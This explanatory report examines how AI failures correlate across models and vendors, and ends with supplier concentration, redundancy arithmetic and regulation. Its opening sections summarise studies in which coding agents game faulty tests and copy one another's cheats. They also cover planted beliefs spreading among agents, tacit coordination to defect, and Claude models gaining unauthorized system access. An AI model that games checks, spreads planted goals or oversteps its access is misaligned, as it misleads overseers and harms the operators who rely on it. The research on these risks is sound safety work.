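An innocent sentence in an AI's instructions can also trigger cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code that merely satisfied the test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Even so, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In a later experiment, Vaid told agents working alone that the system would label code as accepted if it passed the visible tests.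 Of these agents, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 working alone who were not told this. A company that put such a sentence into its standard instructions could cause thousands of agents to cheat at once, even if they never communicated.

Even models from the same company differ in how readily they cheat under such conditions. In another of Vaid's experiments, three OpenAI models cheated 44%, 17% and 9% of the time when their teammates' record contained no accepted cheat.

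### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid then put agents into teams that shared a record of each member's code, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Marking a cheat as rejected gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat still cheated.

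Vaid proposes two explanations. Agents may read acceptance as permission, which would explain why changing only the label mattered so much. Or they may learn from the record that a method works, which would explain why many agents copied a rejected cheat.

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating could spread. Each agent saw the latest code from six neighbors, and one planted agent cheated in every round. None of the code was labeled "accepted". On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when honest agents posted no warnings. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, while the others cheated 2% of the time. Copying was probably not the only cause, because some agents cheated before any neighbor had. In a separate test, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail.

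The spread also had limits. When honest agents posted warnings in the network, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%. On another problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Replacing an agent with a new one also seems to help. In a two-problem experiment outside the networks, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those who had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. This supports the security practice of regularly restoring a clean state.

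All the agents in these networks, and in the team experiment behind the 94% figure, ran the same OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. The main results therefore come from a monoculture and do not show that cheating spread through a mixed network. In a separate test, Vaid showed an accepted cheat to other models. Every OpenAI model tested and two open models, from Meta and Alibaba, cheated more often after seeing it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

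In a more direct test, Hu and colleagues found that cheating spread from one vendor's models to another's. They used two of the models they had trained to cheat, a Qwen model from Alibaba and a Gemma model from Google, and showed code from these two to 14 other models as examples. The table gives the share of submissions that cheated after a model saw ten examples.

| Model shown the examples | Examples from Qwen | Examples from Gemma |
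|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 85% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 77% | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 41% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 17% | 12% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | under 1% | 0% |

Google's Gemini copied the cheat used by Alibaba's Qwen far more often than the one used by Google's own Gemma. Hu and colleagues think this is because Qwen's cheat looked like ordinary supporting code, while Gemma's looked out of place. Most of the open models hardly cheated, but some may have lacked the skill to copy the cheat.

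The vendors rank in opposite orders in the two studies. In one, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 was the most easily influenced model, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost never copied a cheat. In the other, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was the most resistant, while OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna usually copied the cheat. The versions, tasks and cheats all differed, so a buyer could not safely choose a resistant model by vendor alone.

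Whether a cheat dies out depends on how the agents work as well as on which model they use. Hu and colleagues analyzed this mathematically. Suppose each agent sees *k* earlier solutions that passed the checker. Let *θ* be the chance that it cheats when exactly one of them is a cheat, and *u* the chance that it solves the task honestly when none is. While cheats are rare and nobody cheats unprompted, each round multiplies their share of the passing solutions by about

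*R = kθ/u*

Cheating grows if *R* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1, as with the epidemic threshold for computer viruses. If *k* is 5, *θ* is 0.2 and *u* is 0.5, *R* is 2. Easier tasks raise *u* and so lower *R*, because honest solutions displace the cheats. Hu and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they passed code along chains of agents that shared one model. Honest solutions generally diluted the cheats on the full set of tasks, but on hard tasks some cheats persisted after the original cheater had left.

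Mixing in a second model can have the same effect as making the tasks easier. If three quarters of the agents ran an equally capable model that never copied cheats, *R* would fall from 2 to 0.5 and the cheating would die out. But the second model has to be resistant to copying the cheat. Adding Gemini 3.1 Pro to a team of Claude Opus 4.7 agents would have done little against Qwen's cheat.

Goals can also spread through messages. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) planted a belief, with an instruction to spread it, in one of six coding agents. A belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google, but not among agents running GPT-5.4 or either of two Claude models. Harmful beliefs generally spread less well than harmless ones, and a short warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune. Clearing the agents' conversations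 between meetings did not always stop the spread, because agents had saved the message in files. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited" and expect such beliefs to spread less easily in a more varied population of agents.

Using models from different vendors can thus interrupt spread by communication, but only if the models respond differently to the same message, which is not guaranteed. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that mixed teams of models still shared blind spots in writing code, hiring and reviewing papers.

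### Reaching the same plan separately

All of these results fall far short of deliberate, coordinated defection. Vaid's agents each took a forbidden shortcut on their own task without needing one another's help, and the study gives no evidence that they shared a goal or waited to act at the same time. The experimenters planted the first cheat in most cases, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. A preference for owls is even further from a plan to disobey. The study of spreading beliefs comes closest, because some agents discussed how to isolate or remove those that had not joined. But researchers had designed the belief to spread, and seriously harmful actions were rare.

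The experiments show that testing a model alone can badly underestimate what it will do in a group, and that one cue can change the behavior of many copies in the same way. Both findings would matter if a model had a hidden motive, but neither is evidence that it has one.

None of these studies tested whether AI systems can coordinate without exchanging messages. Such coordination would be hard without an obvious signal. If five systems each picked a day of the year at random, the chance of all picking the same day would be about 1 in 18 billion. But if each had an 80% chance of concluding that the next nationwide power cut was the moment to act, the chance of all five acting then would be 33%. Copies of one model have an advantage because each could expect the others to reason as it does.

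Systems from different vendors would have less reason for that confidence. Drexler considered whether very capable systems might infer one another's existence and all decide to collude. He argued that they would also infer that other systems had different aims and opposing tasks, and would see that collusion was risky. A system that guessed wrong would expose itself by acting alone. Using different vendors would therefore make this kind of collusion less reliable, but it would still be possible if their models had similar aims and reasoned alike. More accurate models also share more of their mistakes, so differences in reasoning may shrink as models improve.

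## What would it take to spread critical work across different AIs?

To spread critical work across different AIs, an organization has to know what those AIs have in common, which their makers' names don't reliably show. Kim and colleagues found models from two different companies that gave almost identical wrong answers. And when Cloudflare failed in November 2025, both ChatGPT and Claude became unavailable to many users.

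### The suppliers behind the suppliers

Rival AI companies often rely on the same businesses for computing power. By the end of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had both arranged to use Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's data centers. Amazon, Google and Nvidia design competing AI chips, but TSMC in Taiwan makes the most advanced ones for all three. A bank could use models from two rival AI companies and still lose access to both because of a fault in one cloud provider's data centers.

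The use of models looks less concentrated, at least among developers who shop around. Gordon (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, came from four different Chinese companies in the second week of June 2026. But people use OpenRouter partly because it makes switching easy, so its figures are weak evidence about a hospital or a power company with one long contract.

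In November 2026, Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published a study of these hidden connections, *The AI resilience challenge*. It distinguishes two risks, according to Cueto (2026) in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*. Concentration means that many organizations rely on one provider, model or data center, so a single breakdown stops them all. Correlation means that separate systems make similar mistakes because they learned from similar data or reach decisions in similar ways. Correlated systems can all stay online while giving the same bad advice, so the first sign of trouble may be a run of similar complaints or lawsuits against unrelated companies.

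An insurer has a direct interest in whether its customers' AI failures are independent or share a cause. Suppose it covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of an AI-related claim each year. It expects ten claims a year, and if the failures are independent, it will rarely see more than twenty. If a fifth of each company's risk comes from one shared cause, the insurer still expects ten claims a year on average, but each year there is a 1 in 500 chance that all 1,000 companies will claim at once.

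The study rests on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that the study did not measure how often such failures happen or what they cost. It therefore documents one large insurer's worries well but is weak evidence of how large the danger is. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re also expects flaws in popular models to cause losses in many industries and countries at once, according to Bolivar in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*.

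The study suggests watching for early warnings in insurance, such as higher premiums and new exclusions. By that measure, there was no warning yet in August 2026, when insurers including QBE and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies applied to AI.

### Eighteen days without Anthropic's best models

On 12 June 2026, many users lost access to the same AI models at once. The US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a license to give any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. To be sure of complying, Anthropic turned both models off for everyone.

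When the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5, Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The government let Mythos return first, for selected partners, and global access to Fable resumed on 1 July.

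This was a fairly gentle test. Fable had been available for only three days, so few organizations can have built anything essential on it, though Anthropic said it had already deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. Customers lost Anthropic's best model but didn't have to change suppliers, because its older models kept working.

Even so, an older model was not always good enough. A software project by a writer at ServeTheHome, a computer hardware website, stopped because Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were much less accurate at it. Another developer, who could change models by editing one setting, worked as usual that Monday. That developer had prepared for a switch, but may also have had work that was easier for a substitute model to do.

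Many customers looked at open models, which they can download and run on their own machines. A government can forbid the use of a downloaded model but can't switch it off remotely. The New Stack's *Fable 5 ban* (2026) describes models from Cohere, Moonshot and Zhipu as an instant second source for businesses. In Palazzolo's *Why Open-Source Models Are Benefitting From The White House Clampdown*, developers and executives said they felt burned after building on a model that then disappeared. But the evidence is mostly about what people said they would do. Chinese models' lead on OpenRouter doesn't show that users left Fable, because most of the week covered by the data came before the order.

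Switching suppliers also exposed customers to new versions of the same risk. Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI for help with cybersecurity. The June order applied only to Anthropic, but the US government could issue a similar one to OpenAI, so for a Japanese ministry the two companies share a possible cause of failure, however much their models differ. American companies face a political risk with foreign models instead. The most capable open models are Chinese, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, warns that the US government might forbid American firms to use them. A buyer who fears political decisions therefore needs suppliers under different governments, and the best combination depends on where the buyer is.

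### Three models with one shared cause

Some simple arithmetic shows how much a shared cause matters. Suppose three models each fail with probability 0.01, and a fifth of those failures come from a cause that strikes all three together. Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor method. The shared cause has probability 0.002. The rest of each model's failures are independent and have a probability of about 0.008, so the chance that all three fail is

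*0.002 + 0.998 × 0.008³ ≈ 0.002*

That is 1 in 500. If the failures were fully independent, it would be 0.01³, or 1 in a million.

| | Same model in all three places | Three models, independent | Three models, a fifth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three fail | 1% | 0.0001% | 0.2% |
| At least one fails | 1% | 3.0% | 2.6% |

The first column assumes that copies of one model always fail together.

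Now suppose that an action goes ahead only if all three models approve it, and that a failure means approving something harmful. This is an all-must-fail system. Using three different models cuts the chance of approving a harmful action from 1 in 100 to 1 in 500, which is a useful gain but far short of the 1 in a million we would get if the models failed independently. Most of the gain comes from the second model, which brings the chance down to about 1 in 485. A fourth or fifth would add very little, because the shared cause of failure would remain. The money would do more good if it paid for a different kind of check, such as a person, who would halve the risk by catching half of the harmful actions that all three models approved.

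Requiring three approvals also blocks more harmless actions. If each model wrongly blocks 1% of them, and their mistakes overlap only partly, as before, the three together will block 2.6%.

Suppose instead that each model runs a different power station, and that a failure at any one station could do serious harm, which makes this a weakest-link system. With three different models, the chance of serious harm somewhere is 2.6%, compared with 1% if one model runs all three stations. Using different models still cuts the chance of losing all three stations from 1% to 0.2%. An operator who could cope with one failure but not three should therefore use different models. An operator who couldn't tolerate any failure would be safer using one model and putting more effort into making it reliable.

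The figure of one fifth is an assumption, because nobody has measured it for AI in power stations. Results from a repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents suggest that it isn't pessimistic. In that experiment, a vote among three of the agents' programs failed about 34% as often as a single program, whereas with the numbers used here, a vote among three models would fail 22% as often as one.

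### Capping each model's share

One option is to limit how much of an industry can depend on one model, as Geer and his co-authors proposed for operating systems with their 50% cap. If two models each ran half of a country's power stations and failed as in the example, the chance of losing every station would fall from 1% to 0.2%, but the chance of losing at least half would rise from 1% to 1.8%. Few countries could meet demand for electricity with half their power stations, so a 50% cap would leave the country in the example worse off.

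A better limit would be based on how much the system can lose and still work. Grid operators already keep enough power in reserve to survive the sudden loss of their largest source. If that reserve covers a tenth of demand, no model should be able to shut down more than a tenth of supply. Meeting that limit by using different models would take at least ten with little in common, and ten such models probably don't exist. It may be easier to restrict what any one model is allowed to shut down.

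A cap also lowers quality if the models are not equally good. If the best one makes errors on 1% of tasks and the next best on 3%, dividing the work equally between them doubles the average error rate to 2%. And a regulator who counts brand names would treat two products built on the same underlying model as different, so the cap would need rules requiring sellers to disclose which model they use, which they may resist.

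### Making a model easy to replace

Customers can do more on their own by preparing to switch. In *U.S. Export Control Restrictions on Anthropic Test Boards' Sovereign Strategy*, the consultancy Gartner calls reliance on a single model "a fatal liability" and tells companies to pay for minimum backups now. In another note, Gartner advises building systems that don't depend on any particular model. In practice, this means putting a layer of software between the company's programs and the model, so that the programs send the same kind of request whichever model they use.

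Such a layer works best if programs use only the features that all the models offer, which means giving up some of the best model's advantages. Instructions tuned for one model may work badly with another. The layer also becomes a shared part, much as OpenSSL was for rival web servers. If every request passes through it, a flaw there can cut off all the models or expose the data sent to any of them.

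A connection to a second model is only useful if that model can do the job, which a company can test by giving it some of the work beforehand. The model fees need not be high. In June 2026, Fable 5 cost $50 for a million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text), while DeepSeek's V4 Pro, an open Chinese model, cost $3.48. A company that used Fable 5 and also sent 5% of its requests to V4 Pro would add about a third of 1% to its bill for output. Most of the expense would be staff time, because somebody has to compare the answers and fix the second model's mistakes.

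V4 Pro also shows the limits of a cheap backup. It performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Two later versions of Opus had failed at ServeTheHome's project, so V4 Pro probably would have too. A company whose backup can't do the same work can keep a simpler version of the service ready for emergencies, or accept that some work will wait.

Backups can also fail together, because everybody may need them on the same day. If four suppliers each serve a quarter of the market and one fails, the other three would each have to take on a third more work to replace it. If each has room for only 10% more, together they can take only 30% of the failed supplier's customers. A customer can reserve capacity in advance, but that means paying for computers that usually stand idle. Running an open model on its own computers would spare the customer from competing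 for capacity, but it would have to buy the machines.

People are the backup least likely to share a model's faults, but they can't handle as much work. If an AI handles 10,000 requests a day and the remaining staff can handle 1,000, an interruption as long as Fable's would leave 162,000 requests waiting. The staff would need to know in advance which tenth of the work is most urgent. They would also have to practice the work, since people who only watch a machine do a job gradually lose the ability to do it.

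Zurich and St. Gallen recommend tests of this kind. They say companies should find out whether they can keep critical work going during a disruption, overrule an AI's decisions, and switch to an alternative. They also say companies should trace what they depend on beyond their direct suppliers. This seems to be the study's best advice, because it is useful whatever causes the failure and doesn't require anyone to estimate how similar two models are. Testing a switch from one AI to another can also reveal that both rely on the same data center, even if no contract mentions it.

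### Different suppliers for neighboring jobs

A company can give related jobs to different models instead of giving several models the same job. For instance, one supplier's model could write a payment instruction and another's could check it. Drexler's proposal to set AI systems opposing tasks supports this arrangement, as does Goel and colleagues' finding that AI judges favor models that resemble them. If the first model makes a harmful mistake 1% of the time and a checker from the same supplier misses all of those mistakes, the rate of harmful payments stays at 1%. A checker from another supplier that misses a fifth of them would cut the rate to 0.2%.

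This option needs only two models and uses both every day, so the company learns quickly if one stops working. But if either supplier goes offline, the payments stop unless the company decides to send them unchecked.

The arrangement also weakens confidentiality, because both suppliers see the payment details and a breach at either could expose them. Anthropic adopted a policy of keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks, which it said had real drawbacks with customers. A company that sends the same records to three suppliers with similar policies leaves copies in three more places for an intruder to find.

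Choosing the second supplier well is also hard, because versions of a single supplier's models can differ widely in how readily they copy a cheat. The buyer would have to retest the pair whenever either model changed.

### One model, examined closely

The opposite policy, which has support from the security literature, is to choose one very good model and spend the savings on safeguards. The 2007 Air Force workshop recommended a single platform with extra protection, and Schneier came to prefer one system looked after by experts to two looked after less well. Nogueira and colleagues found that the best single model did slightly better at programming than the best mixed pair.

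A leading model can be tested extensively. Before Fable 5 was released, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups spent thousands of hours in total trying to get around its safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden uses. A company dividing its attention among four models could hardly test each one so thoroughly.

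Anthropic thought that testers would probably find a universal jailbreak for the safeguards eventually, and that no company could yet prevent every smaller one. It planned to make attacks narrow or expensive and to watch for those that succeeded. Testing also can't rule out surprises in real use. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems.

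In the example of the three approvals, a single model would have to fail no more than 1 time in 500 to match three models that each fail 1 time in 100. Better models and more testing might achieve that rate for ordinary errors. But no amount of testing would have kept Fable running on the evening of 12 June, so anyone who chooses a single model still needs at least a modest backup.

### What laws and regulators ask for

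European financial law comes closest to requiring these precautions. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which took effect in January 2025, covers digital services in general, so it applies to a bank that rents an AI model. Before signing a contract for an important function, the bank must consider whether it could easily replace the supplier and whether it already depends on the same company elsewhere. It must weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, including using several suppliers. It also needs a tested plan for leaving the supplier. The law neither requires the bank to have a second supplier nor caps any supplier's share of the market.

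The act also lets European regulators directly oversee technology companies that are critical to the financial system. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Regulators could therefore examine the data centers that two rival models share, but not the companies that make the models. They also couldn't tell from a list of suppliers whether two models make the same mistakes, which is the second of Zurich's two risks.

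The EU's AI Act approaches the problem through the design of individual systems. Its rules for high-risk AI cover safety components in the supply of electricity, so they would apply to some of the systems in a power station. Under these rules, people must be able to overrule or stop such a system. The rules also mention backup plans as one way to make it robust, but their wording would allow a backup that runs the same model.

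US law requires major weapons programs to use modular designs with standard interfaces wherever feasible, so that the Pentagon can replace one company's component with another's. The rule predates today's AI models and was meant mainly to encourage competition and make upgrades easier. It makes replacement possible, but a commander who loses a model during an operation also needs a substitute that has already been tested.
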